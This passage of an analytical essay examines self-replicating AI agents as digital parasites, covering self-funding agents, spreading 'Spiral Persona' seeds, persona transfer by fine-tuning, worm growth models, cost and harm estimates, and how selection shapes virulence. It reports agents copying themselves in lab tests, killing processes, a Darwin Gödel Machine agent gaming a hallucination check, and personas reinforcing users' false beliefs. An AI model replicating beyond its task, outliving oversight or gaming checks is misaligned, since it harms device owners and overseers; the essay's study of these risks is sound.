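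This becomes worrying when nobody is in charge of the copies. Alice might have stopped paying attention, or might have written a prompt that made the agent more independent than she meant it to be. The agent would then need money. It could begin with free hosting or a credit card that its user had given it, and later do paid work, ask for donations, issue cryptocurrency tokens or run scams. If a copy starts with *M* dollars, spends *c* a day on hosting and inference and earns *w*, with *w* less than *c*, it lasts

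*M* / (*c* − *w*) days.

A copy that starts with $30, spends $6 a day and earns $4 a day runs out of money in 15 days. For its line to continue, it has to set up and fund another copy before then.

eggsyntax lists four ways to stop such agents, all with gaps:

- Hosting companies can shut down the servers, if they can find them among all the other programs that call language models.
- Model providers can refuse the requests, but the agent can switch to another provider.
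- Financial companies can block cards, but new tokens are easy to issue.
- Security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent software until its developers fix them.

The harms eggsyntax expects are mostly parasitic: scams, phishing, spam, and the use of computing power and bandwidth. In the post, eggsyntax compares them to the cost of computer viruses and considers them much less serious than a capable model escaping with its weights. In the replies, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such replicators in 2026 at below 20 percent, not counting scams that people start. A commenter gave even odds that the replicators would appear at all by the end of the year. These are personal estimates, and the post reports no observed case.

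The objections in the replies are practical. One commenter, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, found that it was passive, tended to ask permission before doing anything, and needed an expensive model to be useful. Another pointed out that agents often fail the tests websites use to stop bots from registering. The first commenter expected the danger to become real within six to nine months, once open-weight models could do what the best closed ones did in March 2026. Anthropic's October tests, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 spread across simulated devices, suggest that this forecast of ability was reasonable. They don't resolve the objection about passivity, because the researchers had told the model to spread.

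Not all agents of this kind would be parasites. Another commenter argued that people might be glad to trade with most of them, because honest trade makes up far more of the economy than fraud does. An agent that earned its hosting and inference by honest work would take nothing without permission, but one that kept using Alice's card after she had forgotten about it would be a parasite even if it did nothing else wrong.

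### Personas that people pass on

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began to say that their chatbot had "awakened". Adele Lopez had set out to study reports of psychosis linked to chatbots, but found these cases far more common than the psychosis cases. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) calls the chatbots' characters "Spiral Personas" because many of them were preoccupied with spirals. She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and a surge from the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models.

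A typical case began when a user reported that an entity had emerged in the chat. Within weeks the user was posting long statements by the persona on Reddit, and the user's earlier interests had largely disappeared from the account. Many users then took on a project with the persona. Some published manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Others shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chats, or "spores", longer files meant to restore one particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. By July some accounts posted almost nothing written by a human.

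The person is both host and channel here. A user who copies a seed into Reddit spreads it, as the reply function spread Morris II, but the user has to choose to do so.

Lopez judged most of the cases harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs, including an inflated sense of importance. She thinks most cases did not involve psychosis. Some seemed harmless or even good for the user, and the effects she describes range from preventing suicide to causing it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, many users grieved as if a friend or partner had died. OpenAI brought the model back within days.

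One person who replied to Lopez described an episode that lasted from April to late June. They had set out to study the phenomenon but ended up hardly eating or sleeping, feeling invincible, and writing blog posts about an impossible theory of physics. They felt no pain from a broken arm in May. This account is evidence that the experience can be severe, but the person was also short of sleep because of work, and no clinician had assessed the episode.

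Lopez collected her cases by hand, without AI assistance, over about a month, looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. This method is useful for noticing a pattern but poor for measuring it, because she could find only people who posted about their persona, and those with the most dramatic stories probably posted most. She lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users. In her post, she doesn't estimate how many people were affected or how long the harm lasted. She also doesn't report how many cases began with a seed, which matters most for deciding whether anything was replicating.

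### Whether "parasitic" is the right word

Lopez calls a persona "parasitic" if it harms its user while getting the user to help create more personas. She notes that biological parasites needn't intend harm either. In the sense used for computers, parasitic harm comes from using what belongs to the host. For a person, the closer equivalents are time, attention, money and a Reddit account, and false beliefs don't quite fit. A user who spends every evening posting a persona's manifestos may therefore be harmed in this sense even if the manifestos are true.

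One commenter objected to the word "parasitic" because the hosts volunteer. In the commenter's view, people who post strange texts to help what they believe is a conscious being in trouble are making a mistake out of kindness. Calling them infected leaves out their reasons, just as describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches leaves out the reasons of Christians. Lopez answered that consent doesn't settle the matter, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling. Her answer counters the claim that willing hosts can't have parasites, but it does less to show that these users were hosts, because people also give their spare time to causes that nobody would call parasites.

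A simpler explanation doesn't require a replicator. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users will answer mystical questions mystically, and will agree that it has awakened if the user seems to hope so. Millions of people used the same model, so similar conversations would produce similar personas without any text passing between them. A reply to Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues along these lines that vaguely spiritual writing is common in training data and holds some users' attention extremely well, so a model trained to keep people engaged would soon learn to produce it.

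Much of Lopez's own evidence fits this explanation. The surge began shortly after OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 27 March, and the cases became less frequent after it retired GPT-4o. GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced these personas unprompted. In most cases, the main themes seem to have arisen independently rather than being copied from earlier texts, and some users were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts.

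Still, people did write, post and use seeds, and the seeds often worked. A seed that leads a user to post more copies of it is a replicator in the ordinary sense, whether or not it started most of the cases. Douglas argues that the replicator is this pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. If so, a persona may express only goodwill while the text behind it spreads in a way that harms the user.

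It is unclear how much of a seed's content passes to later seeds. One commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could. A seed might likewise trigger behavior the model was already disposed to and contribute little else. An experiment could test this by planting an arbitrary detail, such as an unusual name, in a seed and looking for it in the seeds its users later write. If the detail keeps appearing, text is passing from seed to seed, and selection could then act on differences between versions. If the new seeds are no more like the original than like other users' seeds, the model is supplying the content.

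On present evidence, GPT-4o's agreeableness probably explains most of the cases, and seeds added an unknown number. "Parasitic" fairly describes some relationships between users and personas, but Lopez's survey can't show that a parasite was spreading through the population.

### Moving a persona to another model

The seeds are still available, but the wave of awakened personas is over. *Persona self replication experiment* (2026) attributes its end to OpenAI, which trained its models not to support these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and eventually removed GPT-4o from the chat interface. Users who tried to move their personas elsewhere mostly got poor copies. The post argues that OpenAI's measures worked only because it controlled the weights and was willing to act, and because no other developer offered to host the personas.

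Researchers tested whether a persona could spread to a new model through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected conversations. They took an awakened persona's prompt from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o until it favored that persona. The tuned model, playing the persona, then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve. The two models generated 50 conversations on that basis, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on them. With no persona prompt, the fresh model rated the persona 1.08 points below the average of six alternative identities before this training and 1.38 points above the average afterward, on a scale from −2 to 2.

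They also asked the original to tell its own answers from the copy's. When both had the persona prompt, it was right 29 times out of 50, which is close to guessing. But the original is a doubtful judge of likeness. Against an untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt, it was right only 11 times, so it could tell the two apart but usually mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own. When the copy had no prompt, the original was right 49 times, so the copy still needed the prompt to pass as the persona.

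The same 50 conversations had much less effect on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, raising its preference for the persona from 0.25 to 0.42. But with the prompt added, the original again did no better than chance at telling the answers apart. The researchers arranged all the training themselves, and no one does that for an ordinary chatbot persona. Still, a persona that reaches Llama no longer depends on one provider, because Meta can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

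## How growth and resource use turn into harm

The damage a replicator does depends first on how many copies of it exist. For a worm that picks its targets at random, security researchers estimate that number with an equation that epidemiologists also use for infections in a closed population:

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*)

*I* is the number of infected machines at time *t*, and d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which that number grows. *N* is the total number of machines vulnerable to the worm. *b* is the number of machines that one infected machine takes over per unit of time at the start, when almost all vulnerable machines are still uninfected. The factor 1 − *I*/*N* is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. It starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as the worm spreads, so more and more attempts hit machines that are already infected.

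While *I* is small, growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / *b*, or about 0.69/*b*. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the equation to Code Red, a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Early on, each infected server took over about 1.8 others per hour, which implies doubling every 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), which all three also co-wrote, puts the doubling time at 37 minutes. That is about 60% longer, even though Code Red was closely watched.

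An AI replicator would spread much more slowly. If one started on 100 devices and doubled every three days (*b* = 0.23 per day), it would have to grow 20,000-fold to reach two million devices. That takes log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 doublings, or about 43 days. On day 30 it would have about 102,000 devices, only a twentieth of the number it would reach two weeks later. It would add half of the two million in the last three days.

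This ignores saturation, which matters only near the end. The full equation gives 46 days instead of 43 if four million devices are vulnerable, and 53 days if only 2.2 million are.

The three-day doubling time is an assumption, but a reasonable one. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that Anthropic's researchers wrote of a "doubling time of days". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), they called their estimate of the spread rough because they based it on one type of gadget and one past botnet, Kimwolf. Kimwolf, which is ordinary malware, took several months to reach two million devices, according to Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*.

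The equation also applies only if infected machines stay infected. If owners clean or unplug them at a rate of 10 percent a day, the replicator population in the example doubles every 5.3 days instead of every three. At more than 23 percent a day, it shrinks.

For an AI system, *b* might not stay constant either. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes an Anthropic test in which copies inherited notes from earlier copies. Their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent later. If every step of copying improved that much, the doubling time would fall from three days to about 1.6. But the test covered only setting up the model, and other steps may be harder to learn from notes.

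Even *I* is hard to measure during an outbreak. SecurityWeek reports both Synthient's cautious estimate of just over two million Kimwolf devices and a count of about 12 million internet addresses a week. One device can use several addresses in a week, so the address count probably overstates the number of infected devices.

### Overloaded machines

The equation gives the number of copies but doesn't measure the damage they do. Copies can do damage by competing with the owner's programs for computing resources, as the Morris worm's did in 1988. This slows the owner's programs, but the delay isn't proportional to the number of copies.

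Take the hospital record server from the earlier example, and suppose that a request needs one second of work on average. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and wait their turn, the average response time is

*S* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *S* is the time the work itself takes and *ρ* is the share of the time that the server is busy. A server that is busy half the time responds in two seconds. Suppose that each copy of an agent adds five percentage points of similar work to the same queue:

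| Copies | Share of time busy | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 seconds |
| 5 | 75% | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 90% | 10 seconds |
| 9 | 95% | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit |

The first five copies together add two seconds of delay, and the ninth alone adds ten. The 40-second delay in the hospital example corresponds to a server that is busy 97.5 percent of the time. An agent that started eight copies one at a time and checked the delay after each might reasonably expect two more to increase it only slightly.

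Real servers limit how much any one program can use and reject requests before the queue grows endlessly. But with most shared resources, a growing load is hard to notice until little spare capacity is left.

### Slammer and the saturated network

Network connections also have limited capacity. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had already released a fix. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. Each infected machine sent this packet to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without having to contact each target and wait for a reply as the earlier worm Code Red had done.

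It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a shorter report by Moore's team, and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The growth equation predicts nearly the same speed. A worm that guesses addresses at random has

*b* = *sN* / 2³²,

where *s* is the number of addresses it tries per second and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. Early in the outbreak an infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. This gives *b* ≈ 0.07 per second and a doubling time of about ten seconds.

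Moore and colleagues found that the worm reached its full scanning rate, a little over 55 million packets a second, after about three minutes. By then the copies were competing for bandwidth, so each new one added less traffic. Without that competition, 75,000 machines sending 4,000 packets a second each would have sent 300 million.

Infected machines also competed for bandwidth with everyone else on their connections. A site's link to the internet usually carries much less than one infected machine could send, so a single copy could cut off every computer at the site. Some routers and switches crashed, probably because the volume of traffic and the number of new destinations exhausted their memory or processors. The terminals that 911 operators in Bellevue, Washington, used to enter data failed, as did part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and airlines canceled flights. However,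 the networks of most companies that run the internet's main long-distance links appeared to stay stable.

Slammer carried no destructive payload. SpaceDaily quotes Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. The congestion can't have been a means of spreading, since it also slowed the worm. This is fairly good evidence that the harm was a side effect, but we can't rule out from the code that its author just wanted to see the internet fail, and the researchers didn't know who had written it.

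Many sites began to block Slammer's packets within an hour. This relieved the network, so the harm fell. But nearly all the vulnerable machines were already infected, and blocking didn't remove the worm from them, so the number of copies stayed about the same. Blocking was easy only because Slammer used a port that few people needed. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

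### Welchia, a worm meant to repair computers

The purpose of Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, is less doubtful. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a worm that had started spreading about a week earlier. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw, and restarted the computer so that the fix took effect. It then searched for more machines to repair. It was also programmed to delete itself in 2004.

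The Welchia worm probably left many computers more secure. But it sent a message to one address after another to see which machines answered, and thousands of copies doing this at once clogged networks. Its downloads added to the traffic, and it restarted computers without asking their users. In September 2003, a Welchia infection left the US State Department unable to check visa applicants against its watch list for several hours.

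This congestion was a side effect under the test for intended harm, because Welchia would have repaired computers at least as well if the networks had stayed fast. The restarts are harder to classify. They were a means, because the fix required them, but it didn't require users to lose unsaved documents. This is the same problem of closeness that arose with the nurses. Whether the harm was intended depends on whether restarting a machine and interrupting its user count as one event or two.

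Welchia's author evidently thought about limits, since the worm had an expiry date. An expiry date limits how long a worm lasts but not how much traffic it produces in the meantime, and it relies on every host having the right date. Two years earlier, copies of Code Red were programmed to stop spreading at the end of 19 July, but Staniford and colleagues found that machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive until its code allowed it to spread again on 1 August.

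An agent told to find and repair insecure devices would face the same problem as Welchia. It would have to search for the devices, load software onto them and interrupt whatever they were doing. A well-meant goal would not reduce the harm from these steps unless the agent also took that harm into account.

### Harm to machines that never join

The growth equation leaves out people who are harmed without becoming hosts. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet of devices such as routers and internet cameras, to send Sony's PlayStation Network more traffic than it could handle, which is known as a denial-of-service attack. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the attack also hit Dyn, a company that ran part of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Many people in the United States and Europe then couldn't reach Amazon, GitHub, PayPal,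 Reddit or Twitter.

Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, a harm the attackers intended. If they had to overload Dyn to cut off PlayStation, they also intended the harm to Dyn, as a means. The disruption at Amazon and the other companies was a side effect, because the attack on PlayStation would have worked just as well without it.

In November of the same year, a version of Mirai caused an outage among routers it failed to infect. It tried to enter them through a port that internet providers use for remote maintenance. Many of Deutsche Telekom's routers didn't have the flaw it was trying to exploit, but the repeated requests made them hang anyway, and about 900,000 customers had trouble with their internet, telephone or television service. The man who ran the botnet later told a German court that he had wanted more devices and hadn't meant to disable any. This is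 plausible, since a botnet can't use a router that has hung. The outage was an unintended harm, although he did intend to use the botnet for attacks.

Code Red II, an unrelated 2001 worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, had a similar defect. It infected computers running Windows 2000, but Staniford and colleagues report that its attempts to infect Windows NT caused a crash instead.

Damage of this kind can be worst when a replicator is bad at spreading. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the replicator fails an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* times for every success. The best model in Palisade's break-in tests copied itself in 33 percent of attempts, or about two failures per copy. A 10 percent success rate would mean nine. At that rate, if one failure in a hundred disables a device, a replicator that reaches two million hosts would disable about 180,000 other devices, none of which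 would appear in a count of infected machines. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and nobody has measured the rate for AI agents. Repeated attempts on the same device would lower the total.

### Bills for stolen computing

Criminals who hijack machines often use them to mine cryptocurrency, which means running long calculations to earn newly issued coins. Scripps News quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that hackers already do this with refrigerators and other connected appliances. The owner of a hijacked home device pays for the electricity and probably never finds out. The bill for a stolen cloud account can be enormous, because the thief can rent as many machines as the account allows.

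The victim can lose far more than the thief gains. In 2022 the security company Sysdig estimated that a group called TeamTNT had mined about $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency on cloud servers that cost the victims about $430,000, or roughly $53 for each dollar mined. Such inefficient mining is profitable only because the victims pay for the servers.

These miners took the computing time deliberately. The bill was a side effect, since mining would have worked just as well if the cloud company had charged nothing. The closest known case involving an AI system is Alibaba's ROME agent, whose developers did not report how much its mining cost them.

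An AI replicator on other people's machines would likewise have no incentive to economize. A user who pays for inference stops when more output isn't worth its price, but a replicator whose hosts pay may continue as long as the output is of any use to it. A text-based replicator could run up costs even faster, because a single message can set off many paid requests to a large model. One version of the OpenClaw worm ran up costs this way, though its creators designed it to.

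### The cost of cleaning up

Computer owners also have to pay to remove a program, whatever it was for. The Morris worm destroyed nothing, but dealing with it cost at least one site more than $53,000. An administrator who finds an unknown program can't assume it's harmless and has to check what it has changed, which passwords it may have read and where else it has spread.

Cheap devices can be easier to replace than to repair. Synthient advises people to wipe or destroy TV boxes that have Kimwolf. About two-thirds of Kimwolf's hosts were Android TV boxes with no built-in security, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Replacing 1.3 million boxes at $55 each, the price Anthropic paid for its test boxes, would cost their owners about $71.5 million. A replicator would get at most the computing capacity of 40 data-center processors from the whole fleet, so the cost to the owners would be far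 out of proportion to its gain.

Kimwolf's operators deliberately caused harm by using the devices to relay abusive traffic and take part in denial-of-service attacks. They did not plan to ruin the TV boxes, and would surely have preferred that nobody noticed. Even Kimwolf's background activity was large enough to distort a public statistic. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the botnet briefly ranked above Google on a chart of top websites.

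Kimwolf also scans each host's local network for other devices to infect, so one cheap infected box in an office can mean the organization has to inspect everything on the same network. Krebs on Security reported later in January 2026 that Kimwolf was surprisingly common in government and corporate networks.

### Why harm can grow faster than the number of copies

One reason is that a tenth copy can bring down a server that coped with eight, as with the queue in the hospital example. Another is that many people depend on one shared machine, which may not be infected itself. When Dyn failed, websites whose own servers were working became unreachable.

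Backups also keep harm from growing in proportion to the number of failures. Suppose each town has two emergency call centers, each able to cover for the other, and a worm disables a share *x* of all such centers at random. A town loses its service only if both fail, which has probability *x*². If *x* doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the share of towns without service quadruples from 0.25 to 1 percent. With three centers per town, doubling *x* would multiply that share by eight. In practice, neighboring centers often use the same software and network provider, so they are more likely to fail together, and backups protect towns less than this calculation suggests.

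Some hosts also matter far more than others. If one device in 50,000 belongs to an emergency line or a hospital ward, an outbreak on 100 devices will almost certainly miss them all, but an outbreak on two million will hit about 40. The expected number of these devices hit rises only in proportion to the number of copies, but the kind of harm can change without warning. The first few thousand owners may notice only a slow television, which tells investigators little about what will happen when the program reaches an emergency dispatcher's computer. A program that picks addresses at random can't avoid such devices. An agent could check what a machine is used for and avoid critical ones, but only if its training or instructions lead it to.

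Harm can also level off. Once one copy of Slammer had filled a site's connection, a second copy there made little difference. Harm to a single machine or link usually starts small, rises steeply, and then levels off. The total harm depends on how many machines and links are near the steep part, which nobody can determine from the number of copies.

### What a language model would add

Overloading hosts is the type of harm for which there is the best reason to expect an AI replicator to be worse than an ordinary worm on the same number of hosts. The Slammer worm took up a few hundred bytes of memory. A model with nine billion weights takes up 4.5 gigabytes even if each weight is compressed to half a byte, and it has to stay in memory while it runs. Each TV box in Anthropic's test had only four gigabytes. Running a model also keeps the processor busy for long periods. The larger model that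 Anthropic ran across 15 boxes would need at least 71 hours to set itself up on one new host, with all 15 boxes taking part, which would use more than a thousand hours of their combined running time.

Electricity would also cost more. If inference added five watts to a TV box's power draw, two million boxes would use an extra 10 megawatts. Forty Nvidia H100 processors, which by Anthropic's estimate could do at least as much work, draw up to 700 watts each, or 28 kilowatts in total. The hijacked boxes would therefore use about 360 times as much electricity for the same output. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the boxes' extra electricity would cost $36,000 a day, but each owner would pay less than two cents of that and would have no reason to investigate. The five watts and the price are assumptions, so only the rough size of the gap is reliable.

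The load can fall unevenly across infected machines. In the Toronto worm, according to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*, infected machines with graphics processors ran the language model for smaller devices. A newly infected camera would hardly slow down, but it would add work to a server that belongs to someone else. That server could go from busy to unusable even if no more copies of the worm reached it.

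Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects real AI botnets to look somewhat like this. He told Engadget that most devices would probably hold only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the botnet, and that calling the result self-replicating is misleading. If he is right, slow televisions would be a minor problem, and the owners of the few powerful machines would suffer most of the harm.

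It is less clear that an AI replicator would saturate networks. Slammer did its damage by sending without pause, whereas a model file, though large, has to cross the network only once per copy. Sending a 4.5-gigabyte model over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes half an hour. In the example where the number of copies doubles every three days, sending the last million would generate an average of about 140 gigabits of traffic a second worldwide. Slammer's peak works out at about 180 gigabits a second. The internet carries far more traffic today than it did in 2003, and the copying would be spread over a million connections, so slow uploads in many homes seem more likely than a general failure. A small office with several infected devices could fare worse.

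We can only guess whether an AI replicator would break more devices than a worm with fixed code. It might, because an agent on an unfamiliar machine works by trial and error and can run many more kinds of command. Some agents in the Fudan copying tests killed processes that were in their way. But an agent can also read an error message and stop, which the program that hung Deutsche Telekom's routers could not do.

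Cleaning up might also take longer. An ordinary worm makes much the same changes on every host, so one removal tool works on all of them. An agent that improvises could leave different files and settings on each machine, so somebody would have to examine the machines one by one. No one has yet had to clean up after such an outbreak, and the experiments took place on machines that the researchers could erase.

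Harm inside commercial data centers is the most speculative possibility. A replicator there would have access to much faster processors, each of which costs its owner far more per hour than a TV box. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned future systems could target such hardware but did not demonstrate this in its experiments.

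All these estimates treat the replicator's use of each host as fixed, but it could vary from copy to copy, and it affects how long a copy lasts. An owner who notices nothing will leave a television box running, but one whose television stops working will unplug the box, stopping every copy on it or every group of copies that relied on it.

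## Whether selection makes a digital parasite milder or more harmful

A copy that barely uses its host will probably keep it for a long time but spread slowly, while one that takes all the spare processor time can attack many more machines before the owner stops it. If copies differ in how heavily they use their hosts and pass that difference on, the more successful level of use will become common without anybody choosing it. Current biological theory allows for parasites to become either milder or more harmful. It replaced the view, which many people still hold, that parasites grow milder with time because they need their hosts.

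### What selection needs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The third condition is easy to meet, but it matters only if a copy spreads faster because of something it passes on, rather than because it happened to land on a fast server.

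Selection needs variation, and an AI that spreads by copying its weights produces little. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the ten-thousandth copy normally has the same weights as the first, and selection cannot act on identical copies, however many there are. Differences arise only if a copy compresses the model to fit a smaller machine, trains it further or installs another model, as Claude did in the Palisade tests. The Toronto worm adapted its attacks to each target, but all its agents used the same model, and what an agent works out in this way is lost when the agent stops running unless something records it.

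Models may eventually vary their own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded maths problems. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But each session started from the original weights, so later sessions did not inherit earlier edits. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves, and cheap hosts only have room for small models.

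A large model can also edit a small one. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016 percent of a small model's weights, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* compares ordinary training to natural selection and these edits to genetic engineering. A replicator with this ability wouldn't have to wait for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

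Text varies much more easily. According to a comment on *Personality Self-Replicators*, such an agent can rewrite its prompt at will and switch to another model or other agent software almost as easily. It probably can't retrain the model, because it relies on models that companies host. Its weak point is inheritance, because the same text can produce a rather different character on another model.

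### Notes from earlier copies

Copies can also pass what they learn to the next generation as text, as they did in Anthropic's test of inherited notes on setting up a model. The success rate was 45 percent without the notes and 61 to 84 percent with them, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian news report *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*.

This looks like evolution, but it doesn't require selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of how traits change, separates the two:

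Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a trait, such as the chance of setting up a model successfully, and *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves. A bar marks an average, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an individual and its copies. The first term measures selection, which raises the average when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures change during inheritance. Anthropic's instances improved through this second kind of change, because they could read what had worked and what had failed.

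Selection could add to this. Suppose that half the copies in a population carry notes that give a 45 percent success rate, the other half carry notes that give 84 percent, and each copy leaves descendants in proportion to its success. The average is 64.5 percent. In the next generation it is

(0.45² + 0.84²) / (0.45 + 0.84) ≈ 70.4 percent,

even if nobody improves a word of either set of notes.

The notes in Anthropic's test were about hardware, but notes could also pass on habits for using host machines. If a copy recorded that a machine's owner had complained about its speed, later copies might learn to use less computing power. Such records would be scarce, though, because a copy can't record the reason after the owner unplugs the machine. The surviving notes would come disproportionately from copies whose behavior didn't get them shut down.

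### Parasites that nobody designed

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), is the classic demonstration that parasites can arise by themselves in software. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it into the memory of a simulated computer. Random mutations occasionally changed an instruction. Programs took turns on the processor, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

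Before long, a program of 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the code for copying, so it could reproduce only by running a neighbor's copying code. It had less to copy, so it reproduced faster. The neighbor could still run its own code, so the parasites harmed hosts mainly by filling memory that the hosts' descendants needed. Later, some hosts became resistant. Others became what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite tried to use their code, they took over its processor time and used it to copy themselves.

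Ray hadn't written any parasites, and none of these programs could have a purpose, so Tierra shows that parasitic harm can arise without anyone or anything intending it. But Ray had designed Tierra's instruction set so that a program would often still work after a random change. In ordinary machine code, most random changes either do nothing or break the program, which is one reason computer worms don't evolve this way. Prompts and notes are more like Tierra's programs, because a language model can usually still follow a reworded instruction.

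Tierra also suggests that selection could strip a replicator of the job it started with. The agent that copied itself onto a hospital's computers to finish a calculation might produce a copy whose notes no longer mentioned the calculation. That copy could spend all its time spreading, and would probably leave more descendants than the others. After enough generations, most copies might do no work for anyone. Selection could also remove an expiry date or a cap on the number of copies, because copies without these limits would outnumber those that kept them.

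The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025 by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, applies similar selection to AI agents. A coding agent rewrites its own program, the new version takes a programming test, and working versions go into an archive that supplies the parents of later ones. The best score on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent, although the underlying language model never changed. In a separate run, the researchers scored agents on whether they had stopped inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on, which shows that selection can defeat a safeguard. But people chose the score and controlled the machines, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an escaped replicator would treat its hosts.

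### How much harm pays

Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host. Roy Anderson and Robert May argued in *Coevolution of Hosts and Parasites* (1982) that selection often favors intermediate virulence. One of their examples was the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to reduce its rabbit population. The original strain killed more than 99 percent of infected rabbits. Within a few years, strains that killed somewhat fewer, though still most, had become the most common, because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others. Very mild strains also spread less, because rabbits recovered from them sooner.

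A simple version of the theory carries over to computers. Suppose that the owners of infected machines remove the replicator at a rate *m* for reasons that have nothing to do with harm, such as a routine reinstallation. They also remove it at a rate *a* because of the harm it does. An infection then lasts 1/(*m* + *a*) days on average. If a copy infects *B*(*a*) new machines a day while vulnerable machines are plentiful, it infects

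*B*(*a*) / (*m* + *a*)

machines in total.

Heavier use of the host lets the copy make more attempts, but with diminishing returns. One formula with this shape is

*B*(*a*) = *ka* / (*c* + *a*),

where *k* is the highest possible rate of spread and *c* is the value of *a* that gives half of it. Putting this into the first formula and dividing top and bottom by *a* gives

*k* / (*a* + *cm*/*a* + *c* + *m*).

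The total is largest when *a* + *cm*/*a* is smallest. These two terms always multiply to *cm*, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best level for the parasite is therefore

*a* = √(*cm*).

Let *c* be 0.04 a day. If owners routinely clean 1 percent of infected machines a day (*m* = 0.01), the best level of *a* is 0.02. If they clean 9 percent, it is 0.06. Faster routine cleaning favors rougher use of hosts, because a copy gains little by sparing a machine it will soon lose anyway.

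Cleaning also reduces the number of infected machines, so that is not an argument against it. If *k* is 0.25 a day and cleaned machines can be reinfected, the population settles at the level where each copy replaces itself exactly once. The share of machines infected is then 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the total number of machines that one copy would infect if all others were vulnerable.

| Routine cleaning per day | Best *a* per day | *R* | Machines infected | Owners driven to act, per million machines a day |
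|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 2.8 | 64% | 12,800 |
| 4% | 0.04 | 1.6 | 36% | 14,400 |
| 9% | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |

Raising the cleaning rate from 1 to 4 percent nearly halves the number of infected machines, but slightly more owners lose patience each day, because the replicator has adapted in a way that does more harm to each host. Without that adaptation, the figure in the last column would have fallen to 5,600. At 9 percent, even the best-adapted version can only just replace itself, so it can't persist. The values of *k* and *c* are invented, and nobody has measured them for any AI system. The example shows that a modest increase in routine cleaning can achieve much less than expected, while a large one can end the outbreak.

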